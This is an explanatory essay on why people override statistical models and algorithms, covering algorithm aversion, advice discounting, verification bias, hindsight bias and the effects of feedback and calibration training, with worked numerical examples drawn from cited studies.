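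In the first study, people with no practice stage rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 and their confidence in themselves at 2.70. Among those who had seen both the model's results and their own, the ratings were 2.63 and 2.66. The gap closed because this group had less confidence in the model, while confidence in themselves hardly differed between the groups.

This could be partly reasonable. If people expect a model to be nearly perfect and already know that they make mistakes themselves, seeing both make errors should lower their confidence mainly in the model. But people who had seen both records could also compare them. Their own forecasts had missed by 26.7 percentile points on average and the model's by 23.1, so they should have been more confident in the model rather than equally confident in both. However, a gap of 3.5 points is hard to notice over 15 cases. In the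 larger of the two airline studies, where the gap was much wider, people who had seen both records rated the model higher, at 3.36 compared with 2.90 for themselves.

Overconfidence in one's own skill can't fully explain these results. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster still chose the human. In the last study, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so they weren't judging their own skill. Seeing the model make mistakes still made them less likely to choose it.

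However, people's confidence in themselves also seems to have mattered. In the second study, where everyone saw both sets of results, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how close a forecast had to be to earn a bonus. People who only had to come within 20 percentile points rated their confidence in themselves at 3.20, compared with 2.67 for people under stricter rules. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people under the looser rule chose it less often.

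An easier target helps the model too, so people had no reason to switch to their own forecasts. Moore and Healy found that people tend to overrate themselves relative to others when a task is easy, which suggests that they may do the same relative to a model.

### Discounting advice

People tend to give advice too little weight even when it comes from another person. Researchers measure this by asking for an estimate, providing advice and then asking for a final estimate:

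weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 150 pounds. She then learns that another person guessed 170, and changes her answer to 156. She has moved 6 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, so she gave the advice a weight of 30%.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites earlier work in which people moved 30–35% of the way towards advice on average. If the adviser is one randomly chosen person, people should usually move halfway, because averaging two estimates lets some of the errors cancel out.

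Researchers call this *egocentric discounting* and often attribute it to people overrating their own judgement. It may also happen because people know the reasons for their own estimates but not for the adviser's. They may then stay close to their own numbers without believing that they are better judges in general.

Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight if the researchers attributed it to an algorithm instead of to other people, which suggests that distrust of algorithms is not why people ignore models. They gave 202 people the same estimate of a man's weight, 163 pounds, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. On average, people moved their own estimates 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% of the way when they thought it came from people. The algorithm label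 also made people rely more on advice about the popularity of songs and about romantic attraction.

The people in these experiments still relied too little on the algorithm. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from one person and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. The researchers reasoned that participants should give the person's advice a weight of 50% and the algorithm's 100%. The actual averages were 24% and 34%. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell further short of the researchers' benchmark for it.

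Logg and colleagues then had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus in the airline task. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Average confidence was also higher for people's own estimates (2.86) than for another participant's (2.53), although participants' own estimates cannot, on average, be more accurate than those of other participants. This suggests that overrating oneself is one reason people reject models.

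Still, two thirds of people preferred the model to themselves. They chose before making an estimate or seeing any information about the state they would rank. People usually override a model after looking at a case and forming their own view, when the illusion of validity may have made them confident in it. The experiment therefore shows that most people don't start out believing they will beat a sophisticated model, but they may come to believe it after looking at a particular case.

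A person who has seen the case can give a model too little weight because she overrates her own information or because she underrates the model. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* and concluded that the larger cause was overprecision, meaning that people were too sure of their own information.

### Expertise

Experts have better grounds than most people for thinking they can improve on a model. But in the baseball experiment in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, 1986), people who knew more about the sport picked fewer award winners. They were also more confident and relied less on a rule that was right 70% of the time.

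The rule used only the position of each candidate's team. A baseball fan can easily list things it leaves out, such as how well each player hit that season, and each omission may look like a reason to override it. Some of those facts probably did help predict the award. If the fans had used them well, they should have done better than the rule, or at least better than people who knew less.

It is less certain that confidence caused the fans' mistakes. They were more confident, but they also knew more about baseball, and people who know more can find more reasons to depart from a rule, even if they are modest about their judgement. The researchers could not assign baseball knowledge at random. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could give everyone the same facts and raise only some people's confidence, for example by having them practise on easy cases.

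Professional forecasters made a similar mistake in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments. The researchers compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 members of the public. Both groups estimated a man's weight and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date, then received advice and could change their answers. Members of the public gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm, while the professionals gave advice little weight whether or not it came from an algorithm. When it did, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

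The professionals also discounted human advice heavily, so they do not seem to have especially disliked algorithms. But the two groups differed in more than expertise, because the professionals were older on average and all but three were men. The accuracy result also depends on only three events. For one of them, ignoring the advice would have been wise, because it gave a 12% chance of an event that then happened.

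Experts sometimes improve on a model by overriding it. The macroeconomists whom McNees studied usually did, often because they had newer data. The fans and the security professionals knew a lot about their subjects in general, but nothing suggests that they had similarly recent facts about the cases they were judging.

### Giving the model a constant weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's and give the algorithm about the same weight every time, whether or not they have information that the algorithm lacks. They call this mistake *naïve advice-weighting*. It differs from overconfidence, in which a person gives her own view too much weight.

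Suppose a planner always averages the model's forecast and her own. For each of two products, the model forecasts 100 units and she forecasts 140. Her forecast for cups is based on the same sales history as the model's, but she has mistaken a random rise for a trend. Her forecast for towels is higher because a hotel has told her it will order 40 extra, and the model's data don't include that information.

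| Product | Model's forecast | Her own forecast | Final forecast | Best forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cups: no private information | 100 | 140 | 120 | 100 | 20 too high |
| Towels: knows of the hotel's order | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 | 20 too low |

She overrides the model too much on cups and too little on towels. Changing the weight would not solve the problem if she still used the same one for both products. If *w* is the weight on her own forecast, she misses by 40*w* units on cups and 40(1 − *w*) on towels, so

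mean squared error = 800 × [*w*² + (1 − *w*)²]

This is lowest, at 400, when *w* is 0.5. She is therefore already using the best constant weight, and has correctly judged the average value of her own forecasts. With a weight of 0 for cups and 1 for towels, she would have made no error.

The regression test for oversized adjustments would not reveal her mistake either. She adds 20 units to each forecast, but sales match the model's forecast for cups and exceed it by 40 for towels. The slope is (0 × 20 + 40 × 20) ÷ (20² + 20²) = 1, so her adjustments are the right size overall. To find the problem, the company would have to look separately at products for which she had private information.

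Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their theory in an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%. In a second experiment, showing people which facts the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, reduced error by 25%, presumably because people could see which of their own facts the algorithm hadn't used.

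In a third experiment, researchers went further and encouraged participants to stop averaging and depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%. The planner could do the same by asking how much the things only she knows should change the model's forecast, without making a complete forecast of her own. She would leave the forecast for cups as it is and change the one for towels by 40 units.

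Some of the forecasting evidence fits this theory. In the promotion experiment by Fildes and colleagues, people had useful information about coming promotions but raised the computer's forecasts too little. But the manufacturers' planners overreacted to good news, which a constant weight alone would not explain. People can also make both mistakes, by using the same weight in every case and choosing one that favours their own judgment too much.

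### Do the least skilled overrate themselves most?

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests of humour, grammar and logic overestimated themselves most. On average, people in the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge to notice their mistakes. If this *Dunning-Kruger effect* applies to people who override a model, those with the least to add may be among the most eager to correct it.

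But some of this pattern would appear even if everyone knew exactly how skilled they were. Suppose a group of people are equally good at a quiz, and each averages five out of ten and expects to score five. Those who are unlucky and score three have overestimated their scores by two, and those who are lucky and score seven have underestimated theirs by two. Sorting people by score then makes the low scorers look unskilled and overconfident, although everyone in the group is equally skilled.

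This is an example of *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people with extreme results to get more ordinary ones next time. It affects the Dunning-Kruger pattern because researchers use the same score to sort people and to calculate their overestimation, which is their estimate minus their score. If people's estimates rise by β points for each extra point they score, then

change in overestimation for each extra point scored = β − 1

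Overestimation therefore falls as scores rise whenever β is below 1. If β is 0.3, overestimation falls by 0.7 points for each extra point scored. Luck in the scores lowers β. General optimism can make the pattern look more like the one Kruger and Dunning found. For example, if everyone in the group had expected seven, the low scorers would have overestimated by four and the high scorers would have been right.

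Researchers can remove the effect of luck by sorting people by their scores on one test and comparing their estimates with their scores on another. In the example, the people who scored three on the first quiz would average five on the second. That matches what they expected, so their apparent overconfidence would disappear.

When people differ in skill, some overestimation remains. Someone who gets three right on average but expects five will still overestimate their score by two on the second quiz. This is a real mistake, but it doesn't show that unskilled people have less insight into themselves. If people's guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, as Moore and Healy suggest, a weak performer could guess too high and a strong one too low by the same amount.

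Some evidence also supports Kruger and Dunning's explanation. In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths reported testing thousands of people on grammar and logic. The results best fitted a statistical model in which weaker performers were also worse at judging whether each of their answers was right. If so, weaker performers would overestimate their average performance and also find it harder to choose the right cases to override.

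Even the simpler mistake can cause bad overrides. A low-skilled person who assumes she is average will override a model too often, though she might correct herself at once if she saw how her past overrides turned out. The weaker bail judges, who overrode the algorithm about as often as the stronger ones, may have made this mistake, but nobody asked the judges how good they thought they were.

### Telling the explanations apart

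Someone who overrides a model too often may overrate her own judgement or distrust algorithms. She may also want to keep control of the decision, or give her own judgement the same weight in every case. A record of her overrides would not show which of these explanations is right. An experiment could separate them by asking people to predict how often their overrides will be right, changing the stated source of the model's forecasts, and giving people private information in only some cases.

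| Explanation | Predicted hit rate | If the label says the forecasts come from people | When she has useful private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates her own judgement | Too high | Overrides as often | Gives her own view more weight, but too much |
| Distrusts algorithms | Too high | Overrides less often | Gives her own view more weight |
| Wants control | Can be accurate | Overrides as often | Gives her own view more weight |
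| Uses a constant weight | Can be accurate | Overrides as often | Gives her own view the same weight |

A forecaster has to predict how many of her overrides will beat the model before she sees the results. If she expects 14 of her next 20 to be better than the model's forecasts and only eight are, she is overconfident about improving on the model. If she correctly expects eight and makes the changes anyway, she has some other reason. She may want control, which people seem to value. A 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accepted an imperfect model more readily if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

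A person who bets on their own forecasts over a model's does not necessarily expect to be more accurate. In the 2015 studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster bet on the human.

A person may expect to beat the model because she overrates herself or because she underrates the model. Labelling the same forecasts as coming from an algorithm or from people helps to separate these explanations. If she overrides the forecasts less often when she thinks they come from people, distrust of algorithms explains at least part of her behaviour. Logg and colleagues found that people followed advice more closely when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The experimenter should therefore test the labels again after people have seen some errors, and show the same errors under both labels.

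To test whether people give the model the same weight in every case, an experimenter would randomly choose the cases in which they receive a useful fact that the model lacks. If a person changes the model's predictions too much without such a fact and too little with one, she is probably giving the model the same weight in both situations. Overconfidence alone would not explain why she changes them too little when she knows something important.

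## Why does experience often fail to correct the belief?

In a study reported in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers set a goal for a coming case and estimated how likely they were to reach it. They were overconfident, and those with more years of practice were no better calibrated, even though lawyers find out how their cases end. Asking some of them to think of reasons why they might fail didn't improve their calibration either.

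Someone who overrides a model needs to know how the model would have done, as well as how she did, to tell whether she improved on it. Often she sees only her own results.

### Seeing only the results of one's own choices

In 1978, the psychologists Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth tried to explain why people stay confident in poor judgement despite long experience. One reason they gave was that people usually see outcomes only for the options they chose. A manager learns how the people she hired turned out, but not how the people she rejected would have done. If most applicants would do well in the job, she will see mostly successes however she chooses, and she may take them as proof of her skill.

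Suppose a manager hires 20 people, each time turning down an applicant a model preferred. Sixteen of her hires succeed, but 18 of the applicants she turned down would have succeeded. The table shows one way this could happen.

| Who would succeed | Number of choices | What the manager sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both her candidate and the model's | 14 | Success |
| Only her candidate | 2 | Success |
| Only the model's candidate | 4 | Failure |

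Her overrides helped in two cases, did harm in four and made no difference in 14. But she can't tell which two helped, because she sees only that 16 hires did well. She knows that the other four went wrong, but not that the model's candidates would have done better. If 80% of all applicants were suitable, she could have expected the same 16 successes from picking at random.

Bail judges have a similar problem. On average, they did only 2.4 percentage points worse than the algorithm. That gap would be hard to notice even for someone who saw both results, and each judge sees only her own.

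Einhorn and Hogarth also pointed out that acting on a judgement can help make it come true. A manager who hires people against advice may train them more carefully or give them easier work at first. If the extra help turns two failures into successes, her record improves from 14 out of 20 to 16, and she may credit her own judgement.

### Learning about a machine only after acting

A more careful person might keep track of the model's record and follow the model once it had proved itself. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan show mathematically that this can fail too. They imagine a doctor who decides whether to do biopsies with a machine's help. She knows how accurate she is, but not whether the machine is better or worse. The same steps repeat for every patient:

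1. The doctor and the machine each judge whether the patient has a disease.
2. She combines the two judgements, giving the machine's more weight if she thinks it is probably better than she is. She does a biopsy if the disease then seems likely enough.
3. If she does the biopsy, she learns the truth and updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If she doesn't, she never learns whether the patient was ill, and her belief about the machine stays the same.

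De Véricourt and Gurkan call this restriction on what she learns *verification bias*. The following example illustrates its effect, using invented numbers that fit the assumptions of their model. Suppose the doctor is right about 80% of patients, whether they are ill or healthy. The machine is right about 90% if it is the better kind and 70% if it is the worse kind. One patient in ten has the disease, and a biopsy is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 10%. The doctor should then follow the machine if she thinks it is more likely than not to be the better kind, and otherwise follow her own judgement.

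When a biopsy shows that the machine was right, the odds that it is the better kind rise by a factor of 90/70, about 1.29. When a biopsy shows that it was wrong, the odds fall to a third of what they were, because the worse kind makes three times as many mistakes. Her trust in the machine therefore grows over time only if it is right in more than about 81% of the cases she checks.

Now suppose that the machine really is better, and she follows it for 1,000 patients.

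| Patients | Machine says ill (biopsy) | Machine says healthy (no biopsy) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ill | 90 | 10 |
| 900 healthy | 90 | 810 |

The machine is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients. But she checks only the 180 it called ill, and it was wrong about half of them, so she concludes it is probably worse than she is. The 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared don't count in its favour because nobody tested them.

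She then goes back to her own judgement and biopsies the patients she suspects herself. In another 1,000 patients, these would be 80 ill people and 180 healthy ones. If she and the machine make their mistakes independently, the machine will be right about 234 of these 260, or 90%. Her trust recovers and she starts following the machine again, until its false alarms reduce her trust again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely without her finding out that the machine is better.

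De Véricourt and Gurkan compare this doctor with two others who have simpler habits. One makes every decision alone and only notes what the machine would have said. She always learns the truth in the end. The other follows the machine every time, and she can become certain of the wrong answer. Because she learns only from its alarms, the average change per patient in the logarithm of her odds that a better machine is better is

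*p* × 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3)

where *p* is the share of patients who are ill. The first term is what she learns from correct alarms and the second is what she learns from false ones. The sum is negative when *p* is below about 33%, so if the disease is rare she ends up convinced that the better machine is worse. For a machine that really is worse, the 0.9 and 0.1 outside the logarithms become 0.7 and 0.3, and the sum is positive when *p* is above about 65%. If the disease is that common, she ends up convinced that the worse machine is better.

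The doctor who is free to override the machine has these possible long-run results:

| Machine | When the disease is rare | When the disease is common |
|---|---|---|
| Better than she is | She never makes up her mind, and keeps overriding it from time to time | She learns that it is better |
| Worse than she is | She learns that it is worse | She either learns that it is worse or becomes certain that it is better |

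With the accuracy figures above, the disease counts as "rare" if no more than 33% of patients have it in the case of the better machine, or 65% in the case of the worse one. This assumes that the chance of disease needed to justify a biopsy rises and falls with the share of patients who are ill. Being free to override a better machine keeps her from settling on the wrong answer about it, but doesn't lead her to the right answer when the disease is rare.

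Early luck matters when the machine is worse and the disease is common. Suppose 80% of patients are ill, and a biopsy is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 80%. In 1,000 patients, the worse machine flags 560 of the 800 ill people and 60 of the 200 healthy ones, so 90% of its alarms are correct. A doctor who starts out trusting it will biopsy only the patients it flags, and will probably trust it more and more. If she starts out trusting herself, she will check patients of her own choosing, find that the machine is right about only 70% of them, and probably reject it.

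This doctor's only mistake is to learn nothing from the patients she doesn't test. She doesn't dislike machines or overrate herself, and she applies Bayes' rule correctly to every biopsy. When one patient in ten is ill, the better machine would flag 180 patients in 1,000 and the worse one 340, so she could tell them apart by counting the patients flagged. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who uses this kind of evidence fully always learns the truth. In this example, she would learn it even if she gave the untested patients only half the correct weight. A real doctor might find this hard, because she would need to know how common the disease is and how often each kind of machine would flag a patient.

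Distrust can make the result worse. If the doctor counts each of the machine's mistakes as slightly more than two, her trust falls even while she is choosing the patients herself, and she becomes permanently convinced that the machine is worse than she is, when it is actually better. People who lose faith in a model after seeing it make mistakes may be doing something like this. Giving her own judgement too much weight in each decision harms her learning less because, within limits, it doesn't change the possible long-run results.

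These results come from a mathematical model, not from observing doctors. The radiologists who rejected fewer of an AI's findings by their second year show that reliance on a machine can change with experience, but not that they had learned how accurate it was. The model also makes learning easier than it usually is by assuming that the doctor knows exactly how good she is. A real doctor may misjudge both her own ability and the machine's, and has to correct both mistakes from the same incomplete evidence.

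### Judging a model by one's own answers

People who never find out whether a model was right still form an opinion of it. To see how, Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had people predict whether participants in speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 cases were ones on which people in a pilot study had felt sure and mostly agreed, though the popular answer was not always right. Different groups saw models that gave the popular answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases.

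Participants did not learn which predictions were correct. On ten further cases, they relied more on the model if it had agreed with them before. They seem to have judged the model's answers against their own confident answers.

This makes it hard for people to discover that their confident answers are wrong. Suppose someone feels sure about 20 yes-or-no cases and gets 14 right. A perfect model will disagree with her on six cases, while a model that makes all the same mistakes will agree with her on all 20. If she judges the models by agreement, she will prefer the second, although it can't correct any of her mistakes. Lu and Yin warn that people may therefore rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that would make up for them.

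Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt sure about made people rely on it less if they had mostly agreed with it on other cases they felt sure about, but made no difference if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure about.

In another experiment, Lu and Yin told people the model's accuracy over the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. How much people then relied on the model depended mostly on that figure, and the model's earlier agreement with them no longer mattered much. So people may judge a model by agreement mainly because they lack better information. They can use an overall accuracy figure instead, but they can't learn from it which of their disagreements with the model they were right about.

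### Hindsight and memory

Even when people learn the result, knowing it can change how they remember their own judgement. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff found that telling people an outcome had happened made them rate it as more likely, whether or not it had. They were largely unaware of this effect, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*.

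Hindsight bias could easily keep people who override models confident, though Fischhoff was not studying them. Suppose a planner has serious doubts but raises a forecast from 500 to 800 units. If sales reach 800, she may remember having been sure. If they reach only 500, the signs of weak demand may look so obvious that she expects to spot them next time. When the model's forecast is badly wrong, she may feel she would have predicted the outcome.

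People may also remember their successful overrides better than their failures, but the studies of planners, hiring managers and judges measured what people did, not what they remembered. Even a planner who remembered all her results correctly might not know whether the model would have done better.

### What forecasters do after a large mistake

Planners have better evidence than judges or hiring managers, because sales figures arrive every month whatever they forecast. Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do ‘big losses’ in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts’ behaviour?*, looked at what planners do after an adjustment has gone badly wrong. They used the records of the drug company that Franses and Legerstee had studied, with more than 18,000 adjustments to monthly forecasts for 774 products. For each one, they compared the adjustment with the one that would have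 made the forecast exactly right:

ratio = (final forecast − model's forecast) ÷ (actual sales − model's forecast)

A ratio of 1 is perfect, and any ratio between 0 and 2 improves the forecast. A negative ratio means the adjustment went in the wrong direction. The researchers called an adjustment a *big loss* if its ratio was below −1 or above 3, meaning it more than doubled the model's error. Suppose the model forecasts 100 units, a manager raises this to 145, and sales are 110. She added 45 units when only 10 were needed, so her ratio is 4.5 and her error is 35 units, compared with 10 for the model.

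About a quarter of the adjustments were big losses. Managers were more likely to make a large adjustment the month after a big loss, when 30% of their adjustments were in the largest quarter by size, compared with 23% after other adjustments. They also tended to adjust in the same direction again, so if they had raised a forecast much too far, they usually raised the next one too. They had another big loss 33% of the time, compared with 23% after other adjustments.

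The managers' forecasts were 14% less accurate than the model's in the month after a big loss, but 1.7% more accurate in other months. If the company had used the model's forecast unchanged after every big loss, the managers' adjustments would have made forecasts 1.1% better overall instead of 2.1% worse. Halving the adjustments that followed big losses would have worked better still, which suggests that even those adjustments contained some useful information.

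The researchers considered several reasons why managers might repeat a costly mistake:

- Running out of a drug is worse than having too much of it, so managers might forecast too high on purpose. But this should produce steady, moderate increases, not occasional very large changes, and 42% of all adjustments were downward.
- Managers might expect an unusual month to be followed by an opposite one that evens things out. In that case the model's errors should have been unusually large just before a big loss, but they were slightly smaller than average.
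- Managers might have been right about a coming event and wrong only about the month. The model should then have missed badly when the event finally arrived. In fact, its errors after two big losses in a row were smaller than average.

Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that the managers probably made bold changes based on unreliable information and kept making them after bad results. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations, and had no evidence of what the managers were thinking.

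The managers may not have been reacting to the loss. Franses and Legerstee found that much of their adjusting was habitual, and a manager who adds a large amount to the same forecast every month will have runs of big losses without responding to any of them. Some products or managers may also be more prone to big losses. So the records are better evidence that a large mistake didn't stop managers from repeating it than that it made them bolder.

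Many of the managers may not have known they had done worse than the model. About half of those who answered the company survey made their forecasts without using the model's. If such a manager's forecast was 35 units too high, she would notice the error, but she would have to look up the model's forecast to see that it had missed by only 10. Petropoulos and colleagues say there is some evidence that the managers made this comparison, but they don't say how many did or how often.

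### Where experience does teach

Some people do learn from experience how far to trust themselves. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* says there is some evidence that American weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers show little or no overconfidence. All three groups get regular feedback on their judgements.

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained. She makes the same kind of forecast hundreds of times, so she can learn how often it rains when she says 70%. She also sees the result whatever she forecast, and her forecast has no effect on the weather.

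Bridge offers similar conditions. After the bidding, one side has committed to winning a certain number of tricks, and a player can judge how likely it is to succeed. The players finish the hand whether or not she expected success, so she learns the result within minutes and can then judge the next hand.

The hiring manager has almost none of these advantages. Her results take months to arrive, she gets them only for the people she hired, and she can affect how those people turn out. Lawyers learn the result of each case, but it may take years, no two cases are quite alike, and their own work helps decide the outcome. Planners are closer to weather forecasters, since they forecast the same products every month and see the sales whatever they predicted. But a planner enters a single number without stating how sure she is. When she is wrong, she can blame the size of the error on bad luck,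 and she can't check that explanation against a record of how confident she was.

Good feedback doesn't always correct overconfidence. *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) describes competitive bridge players who predicted their results before each session and learned afterwards how they had done. They knew how good they were relative to other players and remembered their past results without bias, but they still expected to do better than they did. So selective memory can't fully explain overconfidence. These players were predicting their own success over a whole session, which may encourage more wishful thinking than judging a single hand.

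Weather forecasters are well calibrated, but they can't tell from this whether their changes to a computer's forecast improved it. To find out, they would have to compare the original and changed forecasts with the weather on the days they made changes.

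## Does feedback make people better judges of their own overrides?

An organisation could try giving people who override a model the kind of regular feedback weather forecasters get. Researchers have tested several kinds of feedback: the outcome of each case, how well people's confidence matched their accuracy, how the facts of a case relate to its outcome, and how people's records compare with the model's.

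Feedback can improve people's decisions without making them better at choosing when to override a model. Suppose a recruiter makes 100 yes-or-no predictions. She overrides an equation in 20 of them and is right in five of the 20, so she gets ten fewer cases right than the equation. After feedback, she overrides it in only eight cases and is right in two, so she gets four fewer right than the equation. Her accuracy has risen by six points because she overrides less often, but she is still right in only a quarter of her overrides. If she had kept the five good overrides and dropped 12 of the bad ones, she would have beaten the equation by two cases.

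### The outcome of each case

The simplest feedback is to tell people the right answer after each case, but this can lead them to abandon a good rule. In one experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, participants looked at three of a student's grades and judged whether the student had made the honours roll. The researchers told them that answering yes whenever at least two of the grades were As would be right 70% of the time. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) recounts that most people departed from the rule and did worse than if they had always followed it. People who learned the answer after each case departed from the rule more than people who didn't. They can take each of the rule's failures as a reason to try something else.

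Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested in three experiments whether people would use a model more if they were less overconfident. Participants played a new lawyer predicting whether potential jurors thought terminally ill patients should be free to end their own lives. The jurors were real people who had answered an American survey in 1993. For each juror, participants saw five cues: age, political party, whether the person drank alcohol, attendance at religious services, and opinion of sex before marriage. They predicted yes or no and said how likely they were to be right, from 50% to 100%.

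An equation that combined the same five cues was right for 77% of the people whose answers the researchers had used to build it, and for 74% of the people in the experiment. The researchers told participants the 77% figure and warned that the equation might do slightly worse with new people. Participants could click a button to see its prediction for any juror.

In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and then another 60 as a test. Some learned each juror's real answer during the first 120 cases, and some could use the equation. In the test, students with the equation were right 65% of the time, and those without it 61–62%. Students would have been right 70% of the time if they had looked only at each juror's opinion of sex before marriage.

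Learning the answers made no detectable difference to accuracy, to confidence or to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Average confidence was about 76% in every group, so people were overconfident by 11–15 points. People who had received the answers consulted the equation for 30% of the test cases and those who hadn't for 43%, a difference that could be due to chance.

After the test, people who had been given the equation estimated how often they had been right when their prediction differed from the equation's. The researchers reminded them that one of the two had to be wrong each time. The estimate was 61% among people who had received no feedback and 49% among those who had received it, but the true figure was about 25% in both groups. Outcome feedback therefore made people more modest when they looked back over a whole set of cases, but not when they judged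 each one. Sieck and Arkes suggest that a single profile brings a persuasive theory to mind, such as that a religious teetotaller would surely say no, and that a general memory of past errors is too weak to counter it.

People often predicted without looking at the equation, so not all of these disagreements were deliberate overrides. But someone who is right in only a quarter of her disagreements has a strong reason to look at the equation.

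Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, try to explain why other studies of outcome feedback had mixed results. In one study, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't stayed overconfident. In another, learning the answers on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing well. Stone and Opel conclude that learning outcomes corrects people's confidence only if it gives them an accurate impression of how well they are doing. A hiring manager who sees only the people she chose doesn't get an accurate impression.

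A *scoring rule* gives people more information than the right answer does, because it also takes account of how sure they were. The most common one, the Brier score, is

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. It is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that people get the best average score by reporting what they really believe. But according to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), Martin and Mandel found in 2025 that feedback from proper scoring rules did not improve calibration.

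One possible reason is arithmetic. Suppose two people are each right 70% of the time, but one always says she is 70% sure of her answer and the other always says 90%.

| Stated confidence | Score when right | Score when wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The overconfident person has the worse average, but she gets the better score in seven cases out of ten. If she looks at her scores one at a time, she will mostly see good ones and may blame the occasional terrible one on bad luck.

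### Their own calibration

Feedback on calibration avoids this problem by summarising many cases at once. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions and say how sure they were of each answer. After each session, the researchers spent five to ten minutes going over a graph of each participant's calibration and several scores with her. Calibration improved clearly, with nearly all of the improvement coming after the first round of feedback, but discrimination did not improve.

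After the training, people did somewhat better on several related kinds of probability judgement but no better on two others. A planner who becomes well calibrated on quiz questions may therefore still be overconfident about sales.

Training may be more useful if people practise on the kind of judgement they need to make. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied thousands of people who forecast world events over three years. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points. Training reduced the gap, and trained people who worked in teams were overconfident by about one point. But the forecasters were not correcting a model's output, so their good calibration doesn't show that they would have known when to override a model.

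Sieck and Arkes tested calibration feedback with a model present. In their second experiment, 148 paid participants could see the equation throughout and learned the answers to the first 120 cases. Before the test, some also saw three bar charts comparing their average confidence with their accuracy: one for all the cases, one for those where they had agreed with the equation, and one for those where they had disagreed with it. These participants had to say whether each chart showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration.

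These charts gave people almost exactly the information they needed about their disagreements with the equation, but had no detectable effect on their confidence, discrimination, use of the equation or accuracy. Sieck and Arkes suggest that people may have dismissed the results as coming from unusually hard cases, or ignored them.

A simpler intervention had more effect. Every 40 cases, the researchers asked some participants whether they had been right at least half the time when they disagreed with the equation. In the test, these people looked at the equation in about 44% of cases, compared with 28% for the others. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. But they were just as overconfident, and both groups were about equally accurate, at 67–68%. They may have looked at the equation more often only because they had needed to look at it to answer the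 researchers' question and had got used to doing so.

In their third experiment, Sieck and Arkes made the calibration feedback harder to ignore. The 75 participants first judged 60 jurors without the equation or the correct answers. Half of them then saw a graph of their confidence and accuracy, and had to enter both figures from memory. They also had to say whether to raise or lower their confidence, and by how much. The computer didn't let them continue until all their entries were correct. Everyone then judged 60 more jurors with the equation available.

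| Result in the test | No feedback | Calibration feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where they looked at the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Predictions that matched the equation's | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Extra confidence when right | 5 points | 5 points |
| Accuracy when they disagreed with the equation | about 25% | about 20% |
| Their own estimate of that accuracy | 61% | 54% |

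The feedback made people use the equation more and raised their accuracy by four points. Their average confidence was the same as the other group's, so their overconfidence fell from ten points to six only because they became more accurate. Sieck and Arkes had expected this. They think the feedback made people less confident in their own judgement, so they consulted the equation, and that seeing its probabilities then raised their confidence again. In a separate check with no equation, the same feedback lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% and left accuracy about the same.

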